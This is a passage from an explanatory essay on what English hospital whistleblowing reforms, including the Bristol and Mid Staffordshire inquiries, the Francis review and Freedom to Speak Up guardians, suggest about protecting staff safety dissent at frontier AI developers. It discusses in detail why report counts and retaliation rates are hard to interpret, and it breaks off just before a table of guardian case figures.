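# What hospital speaking-up reforms teach about protecting internal safety dissent at AI developers

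## What were hospital speaking-up reforms meant to fix?

Speaking up means raising a concern about danger, wrongdoing or bad conduct with someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A nurse who tells the ward manager that the night shift has too few staff is speaking up, and so is a surgeon who writes to a regulator. "Whistleblowing" overlaps with speaking up, but some people use it for any report of wrongdoing and others only for what a person does after managers have failed to listen. Over the past few decades, health services, including England's National Health Service (NHS), have set up offices, policies and laws to make speaking up safer. Much of this effort followed scandals in which staff who reported harm to patients got no answer or suffered for it.

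Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, face a version of the same problem. Internal safety dissent is disagreement by a developer's staff with its safety decisions, which they may voice to colleagues, managers, the board or a regulator. An engineer might object that the company is releasing a model before the tests are finished, or that managers have played down a worrying result. The comparison with hospitals rests on one similarity, that insiders see hazards before outsiders can. An anaesthetist watches operations that a family only hears about afterwards, and the people who train and test a model see how it behaves before any customer does. If they keep quiet, or if nobody listens, outsiders may learn of a hazard only when it causes harm.

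### Bristol

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary died at a higher rate than those at comparable hospitals. A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy ran from 1998 to 2001. Its *Final Report* estimated that there were between 30 and 35 excess deaths among children under one between 1991 and 1995. These are deaths above the number expected at a typical English unit, so nobody can say which children would have survived elsewhere. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, mortality at Bristol was roughly double the rate elsewhere. Some of the clinicians attributed this to sicker patients, but the inquiry rejected that explanation.

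Stephen Bolsin joined the hospital as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He told the BRI Inquiry that he soon began to worry about how long the operations took. Children were also spending longer on bypass, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs during surgery, than he had seen at the Brompton Hospital. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance. He then collected figures on deaths and showed them to more and more colleagues. In July 1991 he took the minutes at a meeting of the surgeons and anaesthetists, and recorded a sense that outcomes had "been reaching crisis proportions". According to the BRI Inquiry timeline, he was told afterwards not to take the minutes again.

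Bolsin was told to check his data and discuss it with colleagues, including the surgeons whose results worried him. Nobody told him he was wrong to gather it. The hospital formally stopped the operations in 1995, five years after his letter, and even then a few went ahead.

Silence caused very little of this failure. Several people raised concerns, some as early as 1986, and by 1992 a member and an official of the national group that oversaw such specialist centres had evidence of the poor results. Neither shared it with the whole group. The BRI Inquiry panel described a hospital "awash with data" and a "club culture" in which a few people held too much control, under a chief executive who made it known that he did not want problems brought to him. Outside the hospital, the national group assumed that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were checking the quality of care,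 while the college assumed that the group or the hospital was. The panel also insisted that this was not a story about bad people. If that is right, replacing a few managers would not have been enough, since well-meaning staff had failed to act on a warning for years.

The panel therefore wanted staff contracts to grant immunity from discipline to anyone who reported a serious adverse event within 48 hours. Reports would be confidential, and staff who failed to report could be disciplined.

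### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2008, care at Stafford Hospital in England became so poor that hundreds of patients may have died through neglect and maltreatment. By then the Bristol recommendations were several years old, Parliament had passed a whistleblower law in 1998, and the NHS trust, the public body that ran the hospital, had its own whistleblowing policy.

Helene Donnelly worked in the accident and emergency department at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. In 2007 and 2008 she reported short-staffing, a lack of care for patients and the "massaging" of waiting times, by which the government judged such departments. According to *Whistleblowers, gagging clauses and the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry*, an account of the evidence by the law firm Fieldfisher, the inquiry found that the trust had not taken her complaint seriously or given her adequate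 support, and that colleagues harassed her until she left for another job. The inquiry concluded that her evidence "exposed the hollowness of the promises in the ...".

Much of the hostility came from her colleagues. The BBC's *Stafford Hospital inquiry*, a 2011 news report on her evidence, gives her account of threats, advice to watch her back, and being afraid to leave the hospital alone. A junior doctor, Chris Turner, also saw what was wrong in the department, calling it "an absolute disaster", according to The Independent's *Mid Staffs inquiry*. The same article explains that staff warnings mattered so much at Stafford because the regulator at the time relied heavily on trusts' own assessments of their performance. When the trust dismissed a warning, the regulator had little else to alert it.

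### The Francis review

Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired the Stafford inquiry, which reported in 2013. Concern about the treatment of whistleblowers continued, and in June 2014 the health secretary asked him to review how the whole NHS in England handled staff who spoke up. He published the Freedom to Speak Up Review in February 2015. More than 600 people wrote to him, and most described bad experiences: counter-allegations, disciplinary action, referral to their professional regulator, suspension, and difficulty finding another post. Difficulty finding another post is especially serious in the NHS because, as the review notes, it can act as a monopoly employer.

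People who write to an inquiry about whistleblowing are not a representative sample, so Francis also commissioned staff surveys. The surveys drew 19,764 replies, 15,120 from staff of NHS trusts and the rest from general practices and pharmacies. These counts come from the full text of the review, which the HCPC (2015), a regulator of health professionals, circulated to its council. Among the trust staff, 5,020 (35.4%) had raised a concern about suspected wrongdoing, and 4,292 of them described how others had treated them afterwards.

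| Treatment after raising a concern | By management | By co-workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 19.7% (847) | 9.1% (389) |
| Victimised | 17.3% (743) | 8.2% (350) |
| Praised | 8.8% (378) | 15.6% (668) |

More than half reported none of these three reactions from management. Managers were about twice as likely to victimise staff who raised concerns as to praise them. Co-workers were more likely to praise them than to victimise them, which makes Donnelly's department look unusual. After raising a concern, 60.5% were dissatisfied with the response and 30.5% felt unsafe or very unsafe, but 72% said they would probably do it again.

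These percentages cannot be treated as rates for the whole NHS. Lewis and Vandekerckhove (2015), who ran the surveys, acknowledge several weaknesses in *Does Following A Whistleblowing Procedure Make A Difference?* Letters went to the chief executive of each trust, who decided how to tell staff, and some seem to have done nothing. Nobody knows how many people received the invitation, so there is no response rate. People with a bad experience had more reason to reply, which would push the figures up. But the survey reached people still at work, so it probably missed those whom the experience had driven out of the NHS, which would push the figures down. The contrast between managers and co-workers is more reliable because the same respondents judged both.

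The two researchers also found that staff who used their employer's formal procedure were more likely to have their concerns investigated and to be praised. They took this as confirmation that following a procedure leads to better outcomes. That may be true, but data from a single point in time cannot establish it, because a well-run trust may both publicise its procedure and treat people decently.

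Employers also complained to Francis that some staff raise concerns to head off action over poor performance. He accepted that this happens, and he heard from people badly hurt by false allegations. But he argued that a warning can be true even if the motive is suspect, and that the safety issue and the performance issue each need separate attention. The limited evidence suggests that many concerns are sound, though it comes from trust representatives and staff, and neither group is neutral. Among the representatives who described the latest use of their procedure, 42.3% said an investigation had found wrongdoing, and the same share said it had found none. Among staff whose concerns led to an investigation, 68.1% said it had confirmed wrongdoing.

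Francis made only two formal recommendations. NHS organisations and regulators should carry out the report's principles and actions, and the health secretary should review progress at least once a year and report to Parliament. The specific reforms are in the 20 principles and their 38 actions. Managers should investigate a concern and establish the facts before considering discipline. An executive responsible for safety, rather than the personnel department, should be in charge of the speaking-up policy. Staff who raise concerns should nearly always be told the outcome. Chief executives should personally check any settlement that contains a confidentiality clause, and the hospital regulator should be able to inspect it. Staff who could not find work after speaking up should get help to return.

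He also opposed having an outside body take over staff concerns, because he expected delay and bureaucracy, and he saw no case for paying people who report. He instead proposed an independent national officer who could review how a trust had handled a case, then advise the trust or suggest that a regulator issue a direction. Each employer would still judge concerns about itself, at least at first.

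### Fear and futility

Staff gave Francis many reasons for keeping quiet, such as not wanting to look disloyal. The two that stood out in the Freedom to Speak Up Review were fear of what speaking up would do to them and their careers, and "the futility of raising a concern because nothing would be done about it".

UK law and NHS statistics use the word "detriment" for the retaliation people fear if they speak up, such as dismissal, bullying, a blocked promotion or a hostile reference. Researchers use "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. Futility is the belief that the organisation will not act on a concern. A doctor who feels safe speaking up may still stay silent because they expect nothing to change.

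The survey gives a rough idea of how fear and futility compare as reasons for staying silent. Of the trust staff who had never raised a concern and gave a reason, 56.5% had none to raise, 17.9% had one but did not trust the system, 14.9% had one but feared victimisation, and 5.3% did not know how to raise one. In total, nearly 3,400 people kept a concern to themselves, against 5,020 who had raised one. In general practices and pharmacies, fear was more common than distrust, at 10.4% against 7.5%, perhaps because in a small workplace everyone can guess who complained. "Did not trust the system" is an imperfect measure of futility, since a person might distrust a system because it leaks names.

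Later data separate fear from futility more cleanly. The National Guardian's Office's *Fear and Futility* (2023) sorted questions from the annual NHS staff survey under those two headings. In the 2022 survey, which 612,129 people answered, 71.9% said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.7% were confident that their organisation would address the concern. This difference of about 15 percentage points is the action gap.

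Fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up is futile call for different remedies. People deciding whether to speak weigh the chance of preventing harm against the risk to themselves. Protection from retaliation reduces that risk but doesn't make speaking up more likely to work. When the chance of success is close to zero, even a small risk is reason enough to stay silent. Bolsin kept reporting for years and mainly lacked a response, while Donnelly faced both a risk of retaliation and a low chance of success.

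Fear and a sense of futility also reinforce each other, and managers feel the fear too. Donnelly (2024), in *Witness Statement of Helene Donnelly*, written for a later hospital inquiry, describes managers who cannot fix a problem themselves and suppress it because they fear looking inept if they report it to their superiors. Their staff then conclude that speaking up is pointless. In her account, one person's sense of futility often comes from another person's fear. Donnelly has spent years advising the NHS on speaking up, but this is her testimony and includes no count of how often this happens.

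### Three kinds of reform

The first kind of reform gives staff a person to take concerns to. Each NHS trust in England now has a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, whose job is to receive staff concerns in confidence and see that managers answer them. Donnelly held a forerunner of the post from 2013, which she said gave her "a direct line to the chief executive" (BBC, *Stafford Hospital nurse gets 'direct line' for whistleblowers*). Francis encouraged every organisation to consider such a role but did not insist on it, and it became a requirement of the standard NHS contract in 2017. Hughes, who led the network as National Guardian, describes guardians in *Developing a network of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians* (2021) as an extra channel for people who fear the usual ones or have tried them without success. Guardians carry concerns upwards and press for feedback, but do not investigate. The role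 is meant to address both the fear of speaking up and the sense that it is futile.

A just-culture policy is mainly meant to reduce the fear of admitting a mistake or exposing a colleague's. Managers respond to an error based on the kind of conduct involved rather than how bad the outcome was. They support staff who make a slip, coach those with risky habits, and punish recklessness. Francis found more support for this approach than for a "no blame" culture, which would also excuse recklessness.

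Whistleblower laws, the third kind, give people who speak up a legal claim against an employer who retaliates. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers protected disclosures, which are reports that qualify based on their subject, their recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief in them. Francis thought the Act was weak. Its remedies come only after the harm and are hard to win, and in 2015 it did not protect job applicants who were turned away for having spoken up. The Act also does not address futility, because an employment tribunal can compensate a nurse who lost a job for complaining about a ward but cannot order the hospital to fix the ward.

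## How can anyone tell whether a speaking-up reform worked?

A reform that works should leave fewer people punished for raising concerns and more hazards fixed. Both are hard to see from outside, so hospitals and regulators tend to fall back on a number they already have, the count of reports staff make. Since 2003, English hospitals have sent a national database their staff's reports of incidents that harmed a patient or could have done. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, counted 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. The number rose because more hospitals had joined the system and more of their staff were using it, since hospitals cannot have become that much more dangerous in ten years.

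### What a count of reports contains

Three quantities multiply together to give the number on the chart:

reports counted = hazards × share of hazards that staff report × share of reports that someone records

The total number of recorded concerns can rise because a hospital has become more dangerous, because staff have become more willing to speak, or because a new office has started logging complaints that staff used to make to a ward manager who wrote nothing down. In the last case, nobody who was silent before has spoken up. Anyone who sees only the total cannot tell which of the three has changed. The yearly caseload of England's guardians, for instance, started from zero and so was bound to grow at first.

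Amy Edmondson discovered the effect of willingness to report by accident. In the early 1990s she joined a team of Harvard researchers counting medication errors, and she expected to find that better-run hospital units made fewer of them. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she studied eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a questionnaire about their unit and its leadership.

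Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days across the units. Contrary to what one would expect, the investigators found more errors in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the well-led units were readier to talk about their mistakes, and several details support her. The correlation between coaching and errors was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for those that also turned up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no error were unrelated to leadership. A second researcher, who knew neither the error figures nor the questionnaire results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking matched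 the error rates with one unit out of place. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Eight units is a very small sample, though, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson also conceded that data like hers cannot separate the errors people make from the errors investigators detect, so she could not show that the open units were safer. But if her reading is right, an official who ranked the eight units by recorded errors would have ranked some of the best-led ones last, and the units most in need of help would have looked fine.

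A chart of reports can mislead readers about whether a reform worked. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 hazardous events a year, and staff report 100 of them at A and 400 at B. A then appoints someone whom staff trust, and reports double to 200, but nobody fixes anything. B acts on what its staff say and halves its hazards. Its staff still report four in ten, so reports there fall to 200.

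| | Hazards before | Share reported before | Reports before | Hazards after | Share reported after | Reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 500 | 40% | 200 |

At the start, B looks four times as dangerous as A. A's line then rises and B's falls until they meet at 200, when A has twice as many hazards as B. An official who treats reports as a sign of danger would reprimand A for getting worse, although its hazards have not changed, while one who treats them as a sign of openness would reprimand B for becoming less open, although its staff are as willing to speak as ever.

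English officials have used reporting data to judge both safety and openness. According to Howell and colleagues, the hospital regulator looked at reporting rates to judge how safe hospitals were. HSJ's *Trusts ranked in 'learning from mistakes' league* records that the Department of Health published a league table ranking trusts on "openness and honesty", based partly on safety-reporting data. When Howell and colleagues compared trusts using 2011 data, they found no relation between reporting rates and mortality (a correlation of −0.01) or patient satisfaction. Rates were somewhat higher where staff said that their trust encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak but fit Edmondson's explanation, and the researchers advised against using reporting rates to assess safety.

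### Why retaliation is as hard to count

The measured rate of retaliation for speaking up depends on who spoke up and on which of them a researcher can find. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found retaliation in 57–67% of cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They acknowledge that their sample leans towards famous cases and contains only people whose warnings had some success. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* reports a rate of about 8% from a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct, which is part of an auditor's job. The Francis survey's figure for victimisation by NHS managers is 17.3%. None of these figures is wrong, but they come from such different groups that none can serve as a baseline for the others.

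All three leave out the people who never spoke. A 2011 survey of US employees, quoted in CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012), suggests how many there may be. In it, 65% of workers who saw wrongdoing reported it, and 22% of those who reported said they suffered retaliation. Of those who stayed silent, 46% cited fear of retaliation. So out of every 100 workers who saw wrongdoing, about 14 reported it and said they suffered retaliation, while about 16 stayed silent, citing fear, and would not be counted in a retaliation rate.

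For the same reason, the retaliation rate can fall while conditions get worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff raise 100 concerns in a year. Eighty are routine, and managers retaliate over 4 of them. The other 20 embarrass a senior doctor or the board, and managers retaliate over 10, so the overall rate is 14%. Staff hear about the retaliation, and the next year they raise the same 80 routine concerns but only 2 of the embarrassing ones. Managers retaliate at the same rates as before, over 4 routine concerns and 1 embarrassing one. The overall rate drops to about 6%, but 18 serious concerns go unreported. A good reform could push the rate up by persuading staff to raise the concerns that managers least want to hear.

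### Better things to measure

A survey of all staff, not only those who reported, includes people who stayed silent. The US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* compares surveys from 1992 and 2010 in which federal employees said whether they had seen wrongdoing, whether they had reported it and what influenced their choice. The action gap was measured with the annual NHS staff survey, which serves a similar purpose.

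People may not answer such questions truthfully if they think their manager could see the reply. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a way around this at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about their supervisors and randomly assigned them either to direct questions or to a method that gave them deniability (described in VoxDev). Under that method, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint no longer proved that the worker had made one. The researchers can correct for this because they know how often it happens. If software turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes", and 28% of all answers come out as "yes", the true share is (28 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 10%. Deniability raised reported physical harassment by 290% from a base of 1.5%, sexual harassment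 by 271% from 1.8%, and threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%. The size of the effect may not carry over to nurses, but the randomised comparison implies that direct questions can miss most of the worst conduct.

There is a theoretical reason to obscure the response to complaints as well as the record of them. If an inspection follows every complaint, an accused manager can work out that someone talked. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that a successful policy must therefore not respond fully to each report, and recommends getting people to complain first and stepping up enforcement afterwards.

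Following up with people who reported is also useful, since a blocked promotion or a hostile reference may take years to show. Researchers in Australia have repeated surveys of public-sector whistleblowers, and *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, from the state of Victoria's anti-corruption commission (IBAC), notes that the share who were mistreated changed little over about a decade. A flat rate raises the same doubts as a falling one, because the mix of concerns may have changed.

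To check whether staff report hazards, researchers can read a sample of patients' records, list the harm they find, and count how much of it staff had reported. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) examined 498 cases of harm caused by care in 14 Dutch hospitals. Staff incident reports covered 10 of them, and adding patients' complaints and legal claims brought the total to 18, or 3.6%. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that these systems picked up 14% of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Staff had not seen 61% of all the events as reportable. Fear and a sense of futility do not explain that kind of silence, so a reform aimed at them would not end it.

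The HHS inspector general's office repeated the exercise in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025. Investigators asked hospitals about 266 harm events from a sample of patients discharged in October 2018, and hospitals had missed 49% of them (Advisory Board, *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events*, 2025). The 51% captured can't be compared directly with the earlier 14%, because it also includes events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reports. Hospitals had investigated few of the events they did capture, and even fewer had led to safety improvements.

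Record review also finds only harm that someone wrote in a chart. If a nurse warns that the night shift is understaffed, nothing appears in any patient's notes until a patient is harmed. For warnings like that, the best measure is whether anyone investigated, whether the investigation confirmed the concern, and whether the hazard went away. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a whistleblower decides whether to report, colleagues decide whether to back the report, and managers decide whether to accept it. In the model, job protection makes the whistleblower more willing to come forward but does nothing for colleagues, who expose their own conduct to scrutiny if they give evidence. Reports can therefore rise while managers accept no more of them than before, which is a reason to count confirmed concerns separately from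 reports. Ercole has no data, so this is a prediction to test. Counts of confirmed concerns can also mislead, because the employer usually decides whether a concern is confirmed.

### What it takes to show cause

Even a good measure cannot show what caused a change. McCarthy, Dawson and Martin (2020), in *Openness in the NHS*, used survey questions such as whether "my organisation blames or punishes people" involved in errors. To test whether trends changed after the Francis inquiry reported in 2013, they fitted one line to each trust's scores before that year and another to the scores after it. For one measure, the perceived fairness and effectiveness of incident reporting, yearly improvement rose from 0.02 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale. This method is better than comparing two dates because it accounts for existing trends. But every trust experienced the same scandal, press coverage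 and funding changes, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The survey itself also changed, growing from about 292,000 questionnaires in 2007 to more than a million in 2017, while the response rate fell from 54% to 45%.

A comparison group removes much of this doubt. Suppose the share of staff who feel safe speaking up rises from 60% to 68% in hospitals that adopt a reform, and from 61% to 66% in similar hospitals that do not. We can attribute at most the extra three points to the reform, and only if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally. That is a large assumption when hospitals choose whether to adopt the reform, since a well-run trust may adopt it early and improve anyway. Introducing the reform in a random order solves this problem, because chance then decides which hospitals wait. England lost most of its opportunity to do this when the standard NHS contract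 made guardians compulsory for every trust.

Some claims about speaking-up reforms therefore deserve more trust than others. A rise in reports after a reform shows only that people used a channel. Better survey scores in the same organisations make it more likely that the reform helped, but only slightly if scores were already rising. Concluding that a reform cut retaliation or removed hazards requires both a credible comparison group and a measure that reaches silent staff or counts hazards independently, and hospital studies rarely have both.

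### Openness and deaths in English hospitals

Patient deaths are the outcome that matters most, and Toffolutti and Stuckler (2019), in *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates*, compared them with openness across 137 English acute trusts, which run general hospitals. They scored openness using the staff survey for 2012 to 2014. They measured mortality with the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, the ratio of actual deaths, in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, to the number expected from the English average for similar patients. After they adjusted for each hospital's operating capacity, a one-point higher openness score was associated with 6.48% lower mortality.

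The 6.48% difference is sizeable, about a quarter of the gap between trusts near the worse and better ends of the range. *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality*, which uses the same indicator for 2010 to 2015, reports a ratio of 1.12 at the 90th percentile (worse) and 0.877 at the 10th (better).

The link between openness and lower mortality is still a correlation. Staffing could explain it, since nurses with fewer patients have more time both to raise problems and to prevent deaths. Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2016), in *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality*, also studied 137 English trusts and found higher mortality among medical patients where each registered nurse had more occupied beds to cover. Adjusting for capacity may remove part of the staffing effect, but it doesn't account for good management, which could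 improve both openness and survival. Causation could also run the other way, since good results may make it easier for staff to say that their employer handles errors well.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Todesco reports in *When Doctors and Nurses Can Disclose and Discuss Errors*, an article from the researchers' university, that the openness score rose from 13.63 in 2012 to 16.49 in 2014. If each point cut deaths by 6.48%, that rise would have lowered hospital mortality by about 17% in two years, which is hard to believe. Lasting differences between trusts probably account for much of the association.

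Todesco nevertheless writes that openness "translates into lower mortality rates", and the study's abstract includes the claim that greater openness "has improved health care quality". The data don't support either claim. They do contain a hint about futility: the openness score had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of staff who said that their trust took action after an error. The hospitals where staff speak freely are largely the ones where managers respond, so a study like this can't show which of the two might save lives. It also can't show whether the speaking-up reforms worked, because its data stop in 2014 and the reforms began in 2016.

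## Did Freedom to Speak Up guardians reduce retaliation and surface hazards?

The government told every NHS trust in England to name a guardian by October 2016, and guardians handled 38,158 cases in 2024/25. Some of those cases revealed hazards that managers had missed or ignored. There is no good evidence that guardians made retaliation rarer, though, and in 2025 the speaking-up score in the NHS staff survey was the lowest in five years. Guardians may still have helped, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

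### How the role works

Each trust pays for its guardian out of its own budget. Francis wanted the chief executive to make the appointment but otherwise left boards to decide what suited them. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026), new guardians take seven online modules in their first month and talk the job over with an experienced guardian.

Any worker, including students, volunteers and agency staff, can then contact the guardian in confidence. The guardian helps the person decide what the concern is and who should receive it, such as a manager, the personnel department or a director. The guardian then passes it on and presses for a response. In *Uncovering, creating or constructing problems?* (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2020), a director of nursing says their trust's guardian "follows through to make us account for responding to them properly". When the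 case closes, the guardian should make sure the person hears the outcome and ask for feedback. Guardians also record whether anyone has suffered detriment for speaking up.

Guardians can take a problem straight to the chief executive or, if necessary, outside the organisation. They also report to the trust's board, where one executive and one non-executive director are responsible for speaking up. Until 2026 they sent anonymised figures every quarter to the National Guardian's Office, which trained guardians, published the totals and reviewed places or staff groups where speaking up seemed to be failing.

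Guardians have very little power. They are not supposed to investigate, and they cannot overrule a manager, put more nurses on a ward or stop a trust from dismissing a worker, so they have to persuade someone who can. Sometimes that is easy. In *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022), one guardian described a worker whose time off in lieu had been handled against the agreed policy as a punishment for speaking up. The guardian told the manager that this bordered on victimisation. The manager, whose deputy had made the decision, agreed and put it right.

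In another trust, a ward manager warned that a lack of consultant cover was putting patients at serious risk, and senior managers moved the ward manager to a different role. The guardian and a trade union prepared a formal grievance, and management offered an apology and the old job back. By then some of the ward's staff had left in anger, and the guardian doubted that anyone would want to return to what was left of the ward.

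### One title, many different jobs

The interviews with guardians come from a 27-month study, the fullest independent account of the role. Jones and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians in acute and mental health trusts by telephone. They then spent three months in each of six trusts, where they did 109 more interviews and observed about 240 hours of meetings and other work. They also reviewed 34 papers on earlier attempts to get health workers to speak up, and found mostly small studies with the same flaws.

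The guardians had little in common beyond their job title. About half (44 of 87) had a day a week or less for the work, and some had no time set aside. Only 11 were full-time, and 59 combined the role with another job such as nursing, physiotherapy or personnel. Trusts had appointed 54 through open competition and 33 informally, often after a senior manager spoke to them privately. One new director of nursing learned on the second day at work that the job included being the guardian. Whenever trusts asked staff what they wanted, staff chose a full-time guardian recruited through an external advertisement.

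The researchers asked the guardians whether they could do what the role required in the time they had.

| Time for the role each week | Guardians | Fully or mostly able | Partly or not able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 day | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| 2–3 days | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 4–5 days | 15 | 12 | 3 |

Surprisingly many guardians with a day or less for the role thought they were managing. They were judging their own work, and the researchers suspected that some did not want to admit to falling short. Others kept up by working unpaid hours, or by taking time from a clinical job that colleagues then had to cover. Some did only part of the role, answering the concerns that reached them but not looking for patterns or visiting the departments that never called. One guardian with no allotted time had not tried to advertise the role, because there would be no time to deal with the concerns staff might bring.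 A trust like that will report few cases however many hazards it has.

Guardians also disagreed about what to count. Under national guidance, they were supposed to record every case and count each person separately, even when several people raised the same issue. Most of those interviewed ignored the second rule, and one had logged 10 to 12 people with the same concern as a single case. Some left out concerns they passed straight to another department or thought too minor. Leaving out concerns that seem minor can be a mistake, since one guardian who looked into a complaint about a broken shredder found confidential papers lying around the room.

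In the six trusts, leaders' curiosity about what staff had to say mattered most. The chief executive of one mental health trust feared that its top inspection rating would make people complacent, and wanted the guardian to help find problems. Another trust had begun to prepare for the guardian role when inspectors published a very critical report. Morale collapsed, most of the leaders involved in the planning left, and the work stalled.

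Jones and colleagues concluded that the role works best under five conditions: an early strategy that the trust's leaders share, supportive policies, frequent review of the role, enough time and money, and a working climate that favours speaking up. They recommended that trusts make the guardian role full-time and give guardians their own budget, a private place to meet people, and psychological support. They also recommended that the NHS set up a standard national system for recording concerns.

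All of this is sensible, but the researchers rated how closely each trust's arrangements matched the national job description for guardians, not whether retaliation fell or hazards went away. They thought trusts differed too much to compare guardians' results fairly. The six trusts had also volunteered, and leaders who welcome bad news may well have run safer hospitals before any guardian arrived.

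### What staff bring to a guardian

The guardian role came out of scandals in which staff had clear evidence of serious harm, but few people come to a guardian with anything so definite. Martin and colleagues interviewed 51 people between July 2017 and January 2018, when the role was still new: 10 guardians, 28 other NHS staff who had helped to set up or manage the role, and 13 people from outside NHS organisations, such as policymakers and regulators.

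Many of the managers wanted guardians to have a narrow role. They worried that staff would use the guardian to bypass their line managers, or that an eager guardian would stir up problems where none existed. One wondered whether full-time guardians were "touting for business". Several were disappointed that people brought grievances about colleagues or promotions rather than safety concerns. An early national analysis showed a similar pattern, with 32% of cases involving patient safety or the quality of care and 45% involving bullying or harassment.

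The guardians replied that concerns did not fall into neat categories. A complaint about a manager might turn out to be that the manager was keeping staff from doing their jobs fully, which limited what those staff could do for patients. People also raised worries that fit no existing procedure, and one guardian thought that big scandals often start with such worries.

In one case, a member of staff whose work took her round the hospital felt that something was badly wrong on a particular ward. The guardian knew that guardians were not supposed to investigate but went to see the matron, the senior nurse responsible for the ward, anyway. The matron was defensive at first, but after more than an hour she said that nobody else had listened to the concerns that she and her staff had about the ward. A strict ban on investigating works well enough for a clear allegation, which someone else can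 take up, but a vague worry may go nowhere unless the guardian asks some questions first.

Martin and colleagues concluded that guardians may be most useful in helping people with lower-level worries work out what their concern is and what to do about it. Guardians were created in large part to help whistleblowers, but the paper called their value for that purpose "as yet unproven". The evidence is thin, since it comes from only ten guardians, all of whom had volunteered to be interviewed and had an interest in openness. But the conclusion fits the limits of the role. Bolsin, at Bristol, knew what was wrong and had the figures. A guardian could have taken them to the chief executive, but Bolsin had already written to him.

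### Guardians' loyalties and wellbeing

Guardians are employees of the organisations they are meant to challenge. Francis wanted them to be independent, but the guardians in both studies often found it hard to be both independent and useful. One told Martin and colleagues that an outsider on the board might suit a confident consultant, but that a volunteer or a maintenance worker would never approach an outsider. Staff talk to people they see in the corridor. Martin and colleagues therefore favoured guardians who are close to staff over those who keep their distance.

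Guardians who also held senior posts found it easier to get answers from managers, but some staff thought them too senior to approach. One guardian refused an office on the executive corridor because junior staff would not dare to walk down it. Others had no office and met people in coffee shops and car parks, and one resigned after standing in the rain to hear someone's concern. Jones and colleagues warned that a guardian with close ties to the leadership may end up serving the organisation's plans rather than the workers.

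The work is hard on guardians. They described taking several calls in a row from people in tears and then having nobody to talk to, because the cases were confidential. One said they would have left a year earlier without the therapist their trust provided. Another had suffered the kind of treatment that guardians are supposed to protect others from. Other staff had isolated and bullied them, their director was unsupportive, and they had acquired a reputation as a troublemaker. They no longer felt able to continue.

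Guardians were still under pressure when the national office closed. Its support team took 184 calls from guardians in 2025/26. More than a third of the callers wanted support in the role, often because leaders gave them little backing or protected time, and about a dozen calls concerned detriment. That year the office also removed 304 people from its register because they had left the role or had not kept up their training. The register listed 1,519 guardians in March 2026.

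### What the case figures show

Cases brought to guardians rose more than fivefold, from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25. The number of guardians in NHS trusts only about doubled, from 200 in 2017 to 417 in March 2026, but another 1,102 guardians now cover hospices, general practices, private providers and other bodies. Part of the rise is therefore due to wider coverage, and part is probably due to more people learning about guardians and using them. The growth then stopped, with 18,113 cases between April and September 2025 against 18,163 in the same months of 2024. The National Guardian's Office took this as a sign of continued willingness to speak up, but it had also introduced a new records system in April 2025, which could have raised or lowered the count.

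Jones and colleagues found that publicly celebrating each year's increase in cases had given some trusts a reason to seek higher numbers, even though a fall in cases might sometimes be good news.

The mix of cases is a better guide than the total to whether guardians reduced retaliation and surfaced hazards. The figures below compare the share for an earlier year with the latest share, which covers only six months.

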